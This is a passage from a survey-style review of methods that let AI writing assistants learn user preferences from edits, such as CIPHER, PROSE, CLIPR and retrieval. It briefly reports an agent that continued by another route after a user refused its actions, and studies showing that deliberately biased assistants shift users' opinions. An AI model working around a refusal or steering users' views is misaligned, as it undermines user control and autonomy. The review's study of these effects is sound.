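People may also reject output to save effort. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of developers said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. Similarly, the editor may discard a nearly right summary because she can write a new one faster than she can repair it. The system would then count that summary as a complete failure.

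The system could ask her for her reasons, but people rarely answer. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They also cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied. A system should therefore ask only when the answer would change what it does next.

An assistant could also make corrections easier by offering likely ones as buttons. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether LLMs can predict the changes people ask for, using 1,136 real requests from chat logs and showing the models only the conversation before each request. The best model, gpt-6.1-sol, had the right request among its five guesses 47% of the time. Since wrong suggestions are a nuisance, Kikuta trained a second model to decide when to show suggestions. At one setting, the system would show them after only 28%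 of responses, and they would include the right request 62% of the time. But it would also withhold 63% of the correct guesses. Buttons also make the feedback less independent, because a user may click a suggested change that she would never have thought of herself.

### Errors and missing information

Some requests are unpredictable because they contain facts that the model has never seen. In one of Kikuta's examples, an assistant polishes an email asking for a training session, and the user then asks it to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which the conversation had not mentioned before. When a request introduced new information, gpt-6.1-sol's success rate was 18%, compared with 57% for other requests. Knowing the user's taste better would not have helped the model predict the Monday meeting edit, and the edit doesn't show how she likes her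 emails written.

Predictable requests may not be personal either. A fixed list of five popular requests, the same for every user, contained the right one 17% of the time.

Many interventions are just responses to a mistake. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Unlike a misunderstanding, an "overcomplicated" approach may be partly a matter of taste.

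A refusal can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. The magazine editor might likewise reject a summary because of its wording, or because she has decided not to cover the report.

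Chat logs contain a similar mixture. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections: LMSYS, whose users came mainly to test models, and WildChat, whose users wanted help with everyday tasks. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the later turns of longer conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing their request, saying that the answer was wrong, correcting it or asking for missing details. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower average quality than others, and many came from people who were trying to get the model to do something harmful and praised it when it complied. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average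 quality.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn from the content of complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about. It produced one set of rewrites using the complaint and another using only the original question. They trained two smaller models on each set and repeated this for both collections of data, which gave four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 short two-part questions, the models trained on rewrites that used the complaint scored higher in three of the four. On WildBench, a benchmark of longer, more complex requests from real users, they scored lower in all four. The largest gap was between 31.8 with the complaint and 51.7 without it.

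Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The complaints may have helped only with easier tasks. Or, since WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. They changed the models' weights, so their result does not carry over directly to a frozen model. The second explanation would still be a concern for any assistant whose prompt is full of old corrections, because last month's request for more detail may not apply to today's task.

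The system could separate mistakes from matters of taste by asking for a reason at each edit, with one tap for "wrong", "missing information" or "style". This would interrupt the user each time. An LLM could sort the edits instead, but it might sort them badly. In Liu and colleagues' fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better, but a system that relies on one should check the model's labels against a human-labelled sample.

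### Changes the system never sees

Suppose the editor copies a summary into her page-layout program and cuts it by half there. The assistant records an acceptance with an edit distance of zero, although she has made a major correction. Jiang and colleagues' data have a smaller gap of the same kind, because the log records changes to an accepted suggestion only until the tool generates its next one. If a developer accepts some code to see how it fits and deletes it an hour later, the log will still show an acceptance.

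The system could wait and compare its draft with the version that appears in print. It would need access to other programs, and the correction would come too late for the editor's next few drafts. Changes by other people, such as a sub-editor or a lawyer, would also get mixed in with hers. If the system cannot obtain the final version, it should record the outcome of a copied draft as unknown.

### Anchoring on the draft

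Even a complete record of what the editor printed would not show what she would have written alone, because she started from a draft. People tend to stay close to whatever they see first, an effect known as anchoring.

In an early demonstration, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One third wrote alone. The others received suggested continuations from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. Participants with the favourable model were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had an equally large effect in the other direction.

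Some of this was convenience. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The suggestions moved the score by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still moved it by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Most people did not simply accept whatever the model offered. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

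The suggestions also seem to have changed what people thought. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few participants found the suggestions unbalanced, including only 30% of those whose own view the model contradicted.

Later experiments with 2,582 people confirmed the shift in attitudes (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Participants moved towards the assistant's position both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. The study appeared in a journal in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after the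 task and that "nothing helped". These experiments tested opinions on public issues with deliberately biased assistants, so the effect on a preference for short sentences could be larger or smaller.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens, based on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often started reading and judging suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed the ideas in the suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always change the text.

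For a system that learns from finished text, this means that part of the evidence is its own output. Suppose that the editor, writing alone, would open half of her summaries with the main finding and half with some background. With the assistant, she keeps the opening of 80% of drafts and rewrites the rest in her usual mixture. If the assistant always opens with the finding, the share of printed summaries that open this way is

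$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

The system infers that she strongly prefers drafts that open with the finding, keeps writing them that way, and gets the same 90% the next month. If it had started with background openings, it would have inferred an equally strong preference for those. A hundred accepted drafts with the same opening therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. The system can give more weight to words she typed herself, but the survey results suggest that her own words may shift too.

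Asking for the editor's view before she sees the draft gives better evidence. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% when it matched. Because participants answered first, the researchers had a record of each judgement before the AI could influence it. The editor could similarly write the first sentence of an occasional summary before seeing the assistant's version. Doing this for every summary would use up much of the time the assistant is supposed to save.

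Random variation requires less effort from her. The system randomly makes each draft long or short, then compares how often she accepts each kind. Busy days and unread drafts affect both kinds equally on average, so a lasting difference in acceptance must come from the length. If she read every draft and would accept 80% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, about six of each would be enough for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If she reads only 30% of drafts and accepts the rest unread, the rates become 94% and 79%, and the system needs about 40 of each. During that time, half of her drafts have the length she likes less. The comparison also shows only which of two drafts she would rather use, and she might have written something different without either.

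## Turning edits into written descriptions of a preference

Once a system has set aside unread acceptances and corrections of fact, it can have an LLM describe the preference behind the remaining edits in words that a frozen model can use. A description such as "open with the finding" takes little room in the prompt and applies to reports the editor has never seen. But the LLM has to choose one explanation for each edit, and a wrong choice will affect later drafts.

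Gao and colleagues built PRELUDE, a test setting for this approach. It uses the loop of drafts and edits described earlier, and the assistant's goal is to minimize total edit distance. The user has a hidden preference $f^*_t$ that guides her edits in round $t$. Before each draft, the assistant infers an estimate of this preference, $f_t$, from the earlier rounds. Gao and colleagues assume that one description accounts for all the edits in a round, and that an assistant that knew this description would write the drafts that need the fewest edits.

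The assistant summarises documents from five sources and writes emails from four kinds of notes. The user has a different preference for each source. For news articles, she wants a playful story in short sentences for young children. For Wikipedia pages she wants brief bullet points, and for film reviews she wants questions and answers. The assistant is never told the source, so it has to work out from the text which preference applies.

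GPT-4 simulates the user. It is first asked whether the draft meets the preference, and it edits the draft only if the answer is no. Gao and colleagues added this question because GPT-4, when asked only to edit, changed every draft, even those that already met the preference.

### How CIPHER works

CIPHER, their method for this setting, keeps a list of past contexts. It stores each one as an embedding, together with a description of what the user wanted there. Each round has five steps:

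1. CIPHER computes the embedding of the new context and finds the $k$ stored contexts with the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. If $k$ is more than 1, it asks the LLM to merge their descriptions into a short phrase that covers the most common preferences among them. The result is $f_t$.
3. The LLM writes a draft from the context and $f_t$.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER measures the edit distance.
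5. If the distance is greater than a tolerance $\delta$, CIPHER asks the LLM which preference best explains the change, and stores the answer with the new context. Otherwise it stores $f_t$ again, with the new context.

Step 5 includes a tolerance because a barely edited draft suggests that $f_t$ was right, but comparing the draft with the edited version would not reveal $f_t$. An LLM given two nearly identical texts will infer that the user has no preference. Without the tolerance, CIPHER would store that inference for the context in which $f_t$ had just worked.

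### Two rounds with the editor

Suppose the editor's assistant uses CIPHER with $k = 2$ and, to keep the counting simple, a tolerance of two words. Its memory holds three items:

| Stored context | Description |
|---|---|
| Report on house prices | Open with the finding |
| Report on school meals | Keep it short; open with the finding |
| Letter to a contributor | Begin with a friendly line |

A new report on bus fares has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the house-price report, 0.64 with the school-meals report and 0.22 with the letter. CIPHER merges the descriptions stored with those two reports into "short, opening with the finding". The draft begins, "Bus fares rose 12% last year in a dramatic and unprecedented shift." The editor cuts the six words after "year". Because this is more than two words, the LLM compares the two versions and suggests "plain wording, no dramatic adjectives",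 which CIPHER stores with the bus-fare report.

The new description leaves out "open with the finding" because the draft already did that and the edit didn't need to change it. The older items still include it, which is one reason to retrieve more than one item.

The next report is about train fares. The closest contexts are now the bus-fare report, at 0.90, and the house-price report, at 0.70. The merged description is "open with the finding, in plain wording", and the draft reads, "Train fares rose 5% this year, a survey shows." The editor changes "shows" to "finds". This one-word edit is within the tolerance, so CIPHER stores the merged description with the train-fare report, in a single item that contains both preferences.

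Without the tolerance, the LLM would have had to explain why "shows" became "finds". It might have produced "no clear preference" or "prefers the word 'finds'". That answer would probably have been the first one retrieved for the next report on rail travel.

The rule can spread a wrong description through the memory when the editor is too busy to read the summaries. If the editor had used the train-fare summary without reading it, CIPHER would have stored the same description with the same confidence.

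### Results over 200 rounds

Gao and colleagues ran each method for 200 rounds and repeated this three times with different documents. They tried CIPHER with two embedding models, MPNET and BERT, and with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$. The table gives the average total edit distance in tokens for the best version of each method on each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
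| One description from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, inferred again each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five past edits as in-context examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Oracle, given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% on summaries and 73% on emails. The simulated user changed about 165 tokens per summary instead of 241, compared with 33 for the oracle's drafts. CIPHER achieved 37% of the oracle's reduction in editing on summaries and 78% on emails. The email figure is less certain because the three runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 3,000 tokens.

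Using one description for all contexts made summaries worse than learning no preferences. The five sources call for very different summaries, so a description that suits one source makes drafts for the other four less suitable. For example, an assistant that writes every summary as a children's story will produce worse notes on a Wikipedia page than an assistant with no instructions.

On emails, a single description did help, probably because the four email preferences had more in common and were closer to what the model writes by default. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* later scored drafts written without any description on how well they met the PRELUDE preferences, using a scale from −2 to 2. Emails scored 0.86 and summaries scored −0.74.

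Gao and colleagues also checked whether CIPHER had inferred the right preference. They counted a description as correct if its wording was closer to the true preference for that source than to the preference for any other source. For each task, the CIPHER variant that needed the least editing was correct 48% of the time on summaries and 36% on emails, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. Other variants reached 57% on summaries and 49% on emails but needed more editing, so this measure is only a rough guide to how useful a description is.

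The email result is also odd because only 27% of the past contexts that the best variant retrieved came from the same source as the new notes, hardly better than picking at random. Matching descriptions to contexts therefore cannot explain most of the gain. The similarity of the email preferences cannot explain all of it either, since using one description for every email still left an edit distance of 24,562. The tolerance rule may have contributed, because CIPHER stored a description again each time it led to a barely edited email. Successful descriptions thus became more common in the memory and were retrieved more often.

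Using descriptions also took fewer tokens than putting past edits into the prompt. Over 200 summaries, CIPHER processed about 300,000 tokens, including the calls for inferring and merging descriptions. Putting five past edits into each prompt took 800,000, and drafting without any learning took 150,000.

### Comparing drafts with the person's own text

CIPHER asks the LLM to explain an edit once and never checks the explanation. PROSE, the method in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, repeatedly checks its description by writing a new draft with it and seeing whether the draft comes closer to what the person wrote.

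PROSE learns from texts that the person wrote without seeing a draft, so no draft influences her writing, but she has to write the texts herself. Suppose the editor summarises a report. PROSE retrieves up to three of her earlier summaries of similar reports, with the descriptions it inferred from them, and merges these descriptions into one. It then uses the merged description to write its own summary of the new report. The LLM compares this summary with the editor's and makes the smallest changes to the description that would bring the two closer. PROSE writes another summary with the revised description and repeats the comparison. It stops when the summaries match, when the description no longer changes, or after five revisions.

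The LLM then splits the descriptions from all these revisions into parts and scores each part against each of the editor's earlier summaries, from −2 if the summary strongly contradicts the part to 2 if the summary strongly confirms it. PROSE drops any part whose average score is below a threshold, which was 0.5 for GPT-4o. For example, "open with the finding" might score 2, 1 and 2 on three earlier summaries, an average of 1.67, so PROSE would keep it. "Name the city in the first sentence" might score 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.33, and PROSE would drop it because it fits only the latest report.

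The paper tests PROSE on a new benchmark, PLUME, with five simulated users for summaries and four for emails. The assistant knows which user it is working for, and each user provides five texts. The users' preferences, such as using ampersands instead of "and" or imitating old-time radio, are deliberately unlike an LLM's default writing. An LLM judge scores how clearly each part of the true preference appears in the assistant's text, again from −2 to 2. The averages below cover both tasks and four LLMs. The last column places each score on a scale from no preference (0%) to the oracle (100%).

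| What the prompt contains | Score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 | 40% |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 | 73% |
| The person's texts as examples | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE's description and the texts | 1.49 | 88% |
| The true preference (oracle) | 1.83 | 100% |

The paper's headline improvement of 33% over CIPHER is a gain of 33 percentage points, from CIPHER's 40% to 73% on this scale. It does not mean that the texts were a third better or needed a third less editing.

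Most of the gain came from better prompts. The paper also tested a version that infers a description once, as CIPHER does, but uses PROSE's wording for the instructions. It scored 0.74, or 61% on the scale. The new instructions therefore account for about 21 of the 33 points, and the repeated comparison and checking account for the other 12. CIPHER's original prompt calls for "a short phrase" and only "widely used" preferences, which does little to encourage detail. With GPT-4o, CIPHER's descriptions were about 65 characters long and PROSE's about 490.

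Removing one step at a time gives a rough idea of what each contributes:

- Showing the LLM a draft to compare with the person's text, instead of the person's text alone, added 3.8 points.
- Allowing several revisions of the description added 7.8 points.
- Writing a new draft after each revision added 3.2 points.
- Checking the parts against other texts added 1.7 points.

The last check may be more useful than its score suggests. It mostly removes instructions that have little effect on the text, such as "be concise and direct". Removing them hardly changes the judge's assessment, but a person who has to read and correct the list would probably notice the difference.

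With these steps, PROSE used about six times as many tokens as the version that infers a description once. It used the extra tokens during learning, though, and the finished description takes about a tenth of the prompt space that the raw examples need.

### When raw examples do better

On average, putting the person's own texts into the prompt worked better than using PROSE's description of them (84% versus 73%). The gap was largest with the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, which could imitate a style much better than it could describe one. With that model, the person's texts scored about 1.42 and PROSE 0.67.

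With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, PROSE scored slightly higher than examples, 1.35 to 1.32. It scored higher on emails (1.55 to 1.40) but lower on summaries (1.15 to 1.24). PROSE did best when the preference concerned tone, such as being sharply critical. Examples did best when it concerned the form of the whole text, such as a tweet, because the LLMs often listed separate features, like hashtags and emojis, without naming the form. All four models date from 2024. Descriptions improved more than examples as the models got stronger, so descriptions may well have a larger advantage with current models.

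A description can also improve the drafts without accurately describing what the person wants. A judge rated how similar the inferred descriptions were to the true preferences, from 0 to 4. PROSE scored only slightly higher than CIPHER (1.49 against 1.44), although its texts were far better. In one example, the user wanted texts in the style of a tweet. After five revisions, the description listed one or two hashtags, "&" for brevity and fewer emojis, but did not mention tweets. An editor might not recognise her own preference in such a list.

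Using both sources of information gave the best average result, but how they are combined matters. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which an LLM reads four of a writer's past texts and fills in a profile covering 28 aspects of the writer's style. For most aspects, the profile has fields for a pattern, quotations as evidence and habits to avoid. The LLM then writes a draft from the four texts without the profile, and revises it twice using both the texts and the profile.

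They tested this on abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts by real people, and measured how much wording the output shared with what each person had written. The method scored higher than showing the model the same four texts in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10% on average. When the model wrote from the profile alone, it scored lower than the full method in all 27. But a single call scored nearly as high as the full method when it told the model to work out the style from the texts without writing it down, then check its draft against them. The written profile helped mainly with formatting. For the editor's assistant, a description may therefore be most useful as a checklist for revising a draft.

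### Rules from questions, checked against behaviour

Some newer methods ask the person for her rules and use her behaviour only to test them. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method for assistants that choose between several acceptable actions, such as which drink to bring with a sandwich. CLIPR looks through sample tasks for differences that could matter, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about those the person has not yet mentioned. An LLM then turns the answers into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

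While the assistant works, the person accepts each choice or names the one she wanted. CLIPR records the accuracy of each batch of decisions. After the first two batches, it considers changing the rules only if

$$\mu - a > \alpha\,\sigma$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the latest batch, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy so far. Hyk and Saisubramanian set $\alpha$ to 1.5. If accuracy has averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, CLIPR steps in only when a batch falls below 68%. It may then ask another question and propose new rules. Before adopting them, it applies them to the decisions it has already made since the last change, and it keeps the old rules if the new ones would have done worse. CIPHER has no such check, so a single unusual edit goes straight into its memory.

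Hyk and Saisubramanian compared the methods on three sets of household tasks, using an LLM to play a user with fixed preferences. CLIPR chose the preferred action 83% of the time on ambiguous kitchen requests, compared with 73% for the better of two CIPHER versions. The figures were 67% and 58% for fetching objects, and 48% and 44% for tidying a house. The tidying results varied so much between models that the difference may be due to chance. CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer LLM calls than CIPHER.

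Turning the answers into rules seems to have helped. GATE, an earlier method that also asks questions but puts the whole conversation into the prompt, scored 64%, 60% and 34% on the same three tasks. But with PROSE, the raw writing samples worked better than the description. A likely reason is that a conversation about preferences already consists of statements, which an LLM can shorten with little loss, whereas a sample of someone's writing contains much that is hard to state.

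To test the check on new rules, Hyk and Saisubramanian had the simulated user give misleading answers. These answers led CLIPR to propose 33 changes, but it adopted only 8. The check assumes that the user's preferences stay the same and that each past decision has a known right answer. Either assumption may fail for an editor. If her taste changes, a rule that fits her new taste may do worse on her old decisions. There is a known right answer when the assistant chooses from a list of drinks, but a report has many good summaries. An assistant that writes text would need another way to score its old drafts under the new rules, such as an LLM judge, which can also make mistakes.

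### Common faults in the descriptions

Gao and colleagues found that CIPHER's failures on summaries most often came from descriptions that covered only part of the preference. For instance, the LLM often wrote "concise" where the user wanted short sentences. Merging retrieved descriptions made this worse, because if some contained "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged version often kept only the general term.

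Vague descriptions can be correct and still have no effect. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote that a user had "shortened the summary significantly" but did not record the length before or after. Later summaries did not get shorter. "Cut from 160 words to 110" would have given the model a target length. Patel and colleagues' profiles do include such figures. One gave a researcher's average sentence length as 24 words, and the sentences in her next abstract averaged 25.5.

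**Overfitting to a few texts.** An LLM that infers a writer's style from one text can mistake the text's subject for style. For example, PROSE inferred "include personal details about characters" from a single passage, then removed the instruction after checking it against other texts. This check can also remove too much. PROSE once dropped "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user's other texts were full of them, even though only the word "sparingly" was wrong.

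Checking against several texts helps only if they differ enough. The researcher in Patel and colleagues' example had used no personal pronouns in the four abstracts used to build her profile, so the profile included an instruction to avoid them. In her next abstract she wrote "we propose" and "we derive". The editor's assistant could infer a similarly firm and false rule from four summaries from the same busy week.

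Some errors last because the user tolerates them. In PRELUDE, the simulated user wanted summaries of research papers in the style of a tweet, with emojis. By round 111, CIPHER's description of that preference also included bullet points, which belonged to the preference for Wikipedia pages, and it still included them in round 193. If the user accepts a draft with this mistake, the tolerance rule stores the mistake again.

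A model can describe an edit without identifying the reason for it. One of Gröner and Chiou's participants had to adapt a summary of Google's note-taking tool NotebookLM for young children watching television. The participant cut it from 82 words to 35, removing the release dates and the types of customer. GPT-4o inferred eleven preferences from this edit, including brevity, simpler words, the present tense, less passive voice and no imagery, with no mention of children in any of them.

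The prompt probably contributed to this, because it included instructions to consider a long list of features, including word choice, tense, imagery and formality, and to infer preferences even from what the user had left unchanged. Many of the eleven preferences follow that list. "Elimination of specific details, such as release dates" accurately describes the edit, but an assistant that applied it to a summary for investors would remove the details they most need. The description "written for young children" would have explained most of the changes and made clear where they apply.

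The person can usually give the reason for an edit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prepare possible reasons in advance. They ask an LLM why someone might choose either option in each of many pairs, then condense the answers into ten or fifteen factors. After each choice, their system shows the person short statements about the factors on which the two options differed most. She can confirm or remove each statement, or change its strength on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". Similarly, after an editor cuts an opening sentence, an editing assistant could offer "no introductions", "under 150 words" and "only this time", and store the one she picks.

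## Retrieved examples and per-user fine-tuning as alternatives to written descriptions

A description is only as good as the LLM's explanation of the edits it is based on. A system can skip the explanation by putting some of the editor's past cases directly into the prompt, or by training the model on them so that its weights reflect her habits.

### Retrieving past cases

Much of the research on retrieving personal examples uses seven tasks introduced in *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023). The right answer in each task depends on the person. For instance, a model has to predict which of two papers a researcher will cite, how many stars a shopper will give a product, or what headline a journalist will write. Each person has a profile of past inputs and the outputs they produced or approved. The magazine editor's profile would contain reports and the summaries she printed.

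For a new input $x$, the system searches the profile $P_u$ of user $u$ for the $k$ items that match best and writes them into the prompt:

$$\bar{x} = \phi_p\big(x,\ \mathcal{R}(\phi_q(x), P_u, k)\big)$$

Here $\phi_q$ turns the input into a search query, $\mathcal{R}$ is the retrieval method and $\phi_p$ assembles the prompt.

Salemi and colleagues compared several retrieval methods. BM25 scores items by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, while Contriever compares embeddings. The table shows results with one retrieved item, for a small model trained on the tasks but not on these people. The score for email subjects, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the model's subject line shares with the one the person wrote.

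| Item in the prompt | Choosing a citation (accuracy) | Email subject (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.518 | 0.379 |
| Random, from anyone | 0.539 | 0.473 |
| Random, from this person | 0.598 | 0.486 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 0.649 | 0.586 |
| Chosen by Contriever | 0.688 | 0.572 |

In writing email subject lines, a random example from anyone's profile gave nearly half of the best improvement, probably because it showed the model what a subject line usually looks like. A better score with examples therefore does not prove that the model has learned anything specific to the user.

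Later systems differ in what they search and how they rank the results. *MIRROR* (2026) indexes both the input and the output of each past case, so a search can match the wording of an old summary as well as the report it summarizes. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trains the retrieval component for these tasks and improves on earlier results by 5.5% on average.

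### Similar cases and useful cases

Most of these systems measure relevance by the similarity between embeddings, as *LUCid* (2026) points out. But an important case may look unrelated to the task. *Jetriever* (2026) describes a user who once mentioned having high blood pressure and now asks for a cold medicine. This user should avoid common decongestants, but the request shares hardly any words with the diagnosis. Among 241 stored exchanges, BM25 ranked the diagnosis 178th and an embedding model ranked it 54th. Jetriever, which ranks by usefulness, ranked it first. Over 125 such requests, BM25 placed the crucial exchange in its top five only six times. The benchmark's designers chose requests with few verbal clues, so similarity search should do better on ordinary ones.

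A similar past case can also mislead the model. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants relaxing films for Friday night. The closest match in the user's history mentions Friday night but expresses a taste for suspense. A record about wanting to unwind would be more helpful. Adding a third record, about comedies for young children, could make the answer worse again, although that record looks useful on its own.

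The PURPLE method learns which combinations of records work. It scores each of the 20 most similar records. During training, it draws records one at a time, each with a probability equal to its score divided by the total score of the records still available. If three records score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it draws the first and then the second with probability $0.6 \times 0.3/0.4 = 0.45$. For each sample of records, it measures the probability that the frozen model assigns to the text the person actually wrote, and it raises the scores of records that make this text more probable. After training, it puts the five highest-scoring records into the prompt.

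On film tagging, selecting examples with PURPLE instead of Contriever raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.2% to 49.6%. The gain was only 0.4 points with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model may need less help selecting examples. Human evaluators judging 250 paraphrased tweets preferred PURPLE's version to that of another selection method 57% of the time.

In *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), which covers generating reviews of books, films and music, the simpler rule of using a person's most recent reviews as examples worked better than using the most similar ones. For an editor whose taste is changing, last month's summaries might also be better examples than a close match from two years ago.

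More examples do not always help. *APeB* (2026) found that 6 and 60 past records gave very similar accuracy when a model had to pick a product for a vaguely worded request. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested different numbers of records on six of the LaMP tasks and found that quality was highest with five. Even with five records, the result was worse than with none in 23% of cases, and with ten this rose to 32%.

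ENOUGH is a small controller that adds records from a user's history to the prompt one at a time. It can stop after any record or before adding the first. It is trained to weigh the expected improvement against the number of tokens used, with extra credit for records that help more than matching records from other people. ENOUGH used 510 tokens of history per prompt on average, compared with 905 for PURPLE, and scored about 3.5% higher on a combined measure of quality.

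### Ranking by the user's reactions

These methods learn what is useful from texts that people have already written. *Promptile* also uses the person's reactions to what it retrieves. It stores fragments of her past prompts, such as "No more than fifty words", with a note of the situation each came from. To rank a fragment, it calculates

$$S = 0.7\,S_{\text{in}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{chat}}$$

where $S_{\text{in}}$ is the average similarity of the user's current input to the fragment and to its original situation, and $S_{\text{chat}}$ is the same average for the rest of the conversation. Suppose the editor asks for a news summary. The fragment "open with the finding" has a similarity of only 0.4 to her request, but its original situation, an earlier news summary, has 0.8, so $S_{\text{in}}$ is 0.6. If $S_{\text{chat}}$ is 0.4, the fragment scores 0.54. Without the note about its origin, it would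 probably have ranked much lower.

Promptile retrieves five fragments from each of three categories, and an LLM removes those that do not suit the task. The user can then delete, reword or rearrange the rest. These changes raise or lower the fragments' priority in later suggestions.

Sixteen students tried the tool on short reading tasks, using fragments from their own chat histories. They typed an average of 51 characters per task, compared with 92 in ChatGPT with memory on. Fifteen changed at least one suggestion, and they deleted fragments about four times as often as they reworded them. A system would therefore get plenty of feedback, though a deletion may mean only that a fragment did not suit that task. The study did not test whether changing the priorities improves later suggestions, and one 15-minute task per tool was probably too little to show this.

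### What a description leaves out

Raw examples contain everything that a description of them could contain, but they take up more space, and nobody can check them at a glance. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used ratings to measure how much information a description loses. One LLM, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that would explain them. A second LLM, the decoder, reads the profile and predicts how the person will rate new items. The researchers kept the encoder's weights fixed, trained the decoder on half of the raters, and tested it on the other half.

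The decoder assigns a probability to every possible rating. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rating the person chose, so better predictions mean a lower loss. The usable information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

$$I(\text{profile}) = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}) - H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}, \text{profile})$$

Here $H$ is the average loss of a decoder trained with the information after the bar. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with the raw examples and 0.86 with the profile. The examples then contain 0.20 units of usable information and the profile contains 0.14, so the profile keeps 70% of that information.

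Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. They were also more informative than demographics such as age and gender in every dataset that included demographics, except the one on political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Combining the two generally gave the best predictions. So an assistant would learn more from a few of the editor's decisions than from her age and profession.

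These raters chose among two to seven options. A rewritten paragraph contains far more detail than such a choice, so a description of someone's writing may well lose a larger share of it. PROSE's descriptions, for instance, captured less of a person's style on average than the texts they came from.

The loss can matter even for ratings. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared written personas with retrieved examples for 200 people on each of two tasks. The two did about equally well at sorting items into categories, but the main persona method's average error in predicting star ratings was 0.175 stars larger than that of retrieved examples. Byrne and colleagues point out that examples preserve a person's exact calibration. A model can infer from a few past reviews whether someone gives three stars or four with a mildly critical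 review, which it cannot infer from the description "generous reviewer."

They also tried to improve the personas by automatically evolving the instruction for writing them. The evolved instruction did no better than their handwritten one, or than one evolved on scrambled data, in which each persona came from someone else's history. The search apparently improved the instruction's general wording but not how well it adapted personas to each person.

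### New users

A new user has no past cases to retrieve or describe. LaMP's test for new users doesn't cover this situation, because each user comes with a profile and is new only to the trained model. A system with no history for a user has to draw on other people's. CFRAG, as summarised in *Less Is Personal*, adds the histories of similar users to the pool it searches.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues measured how much retrieved records raised the average log-probability per token of the text a person really wrote. The person's own records raised it by 0.041, other people's records matched for content and relevance raised it by 0.024, and another person's whole profile raised it by 0.005. Another person's example can therefore be useful if it closely matches the task, but that person may have made the opposite choice. For instance, a colleague of the editor's might have lengthened a summary of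 the same report.

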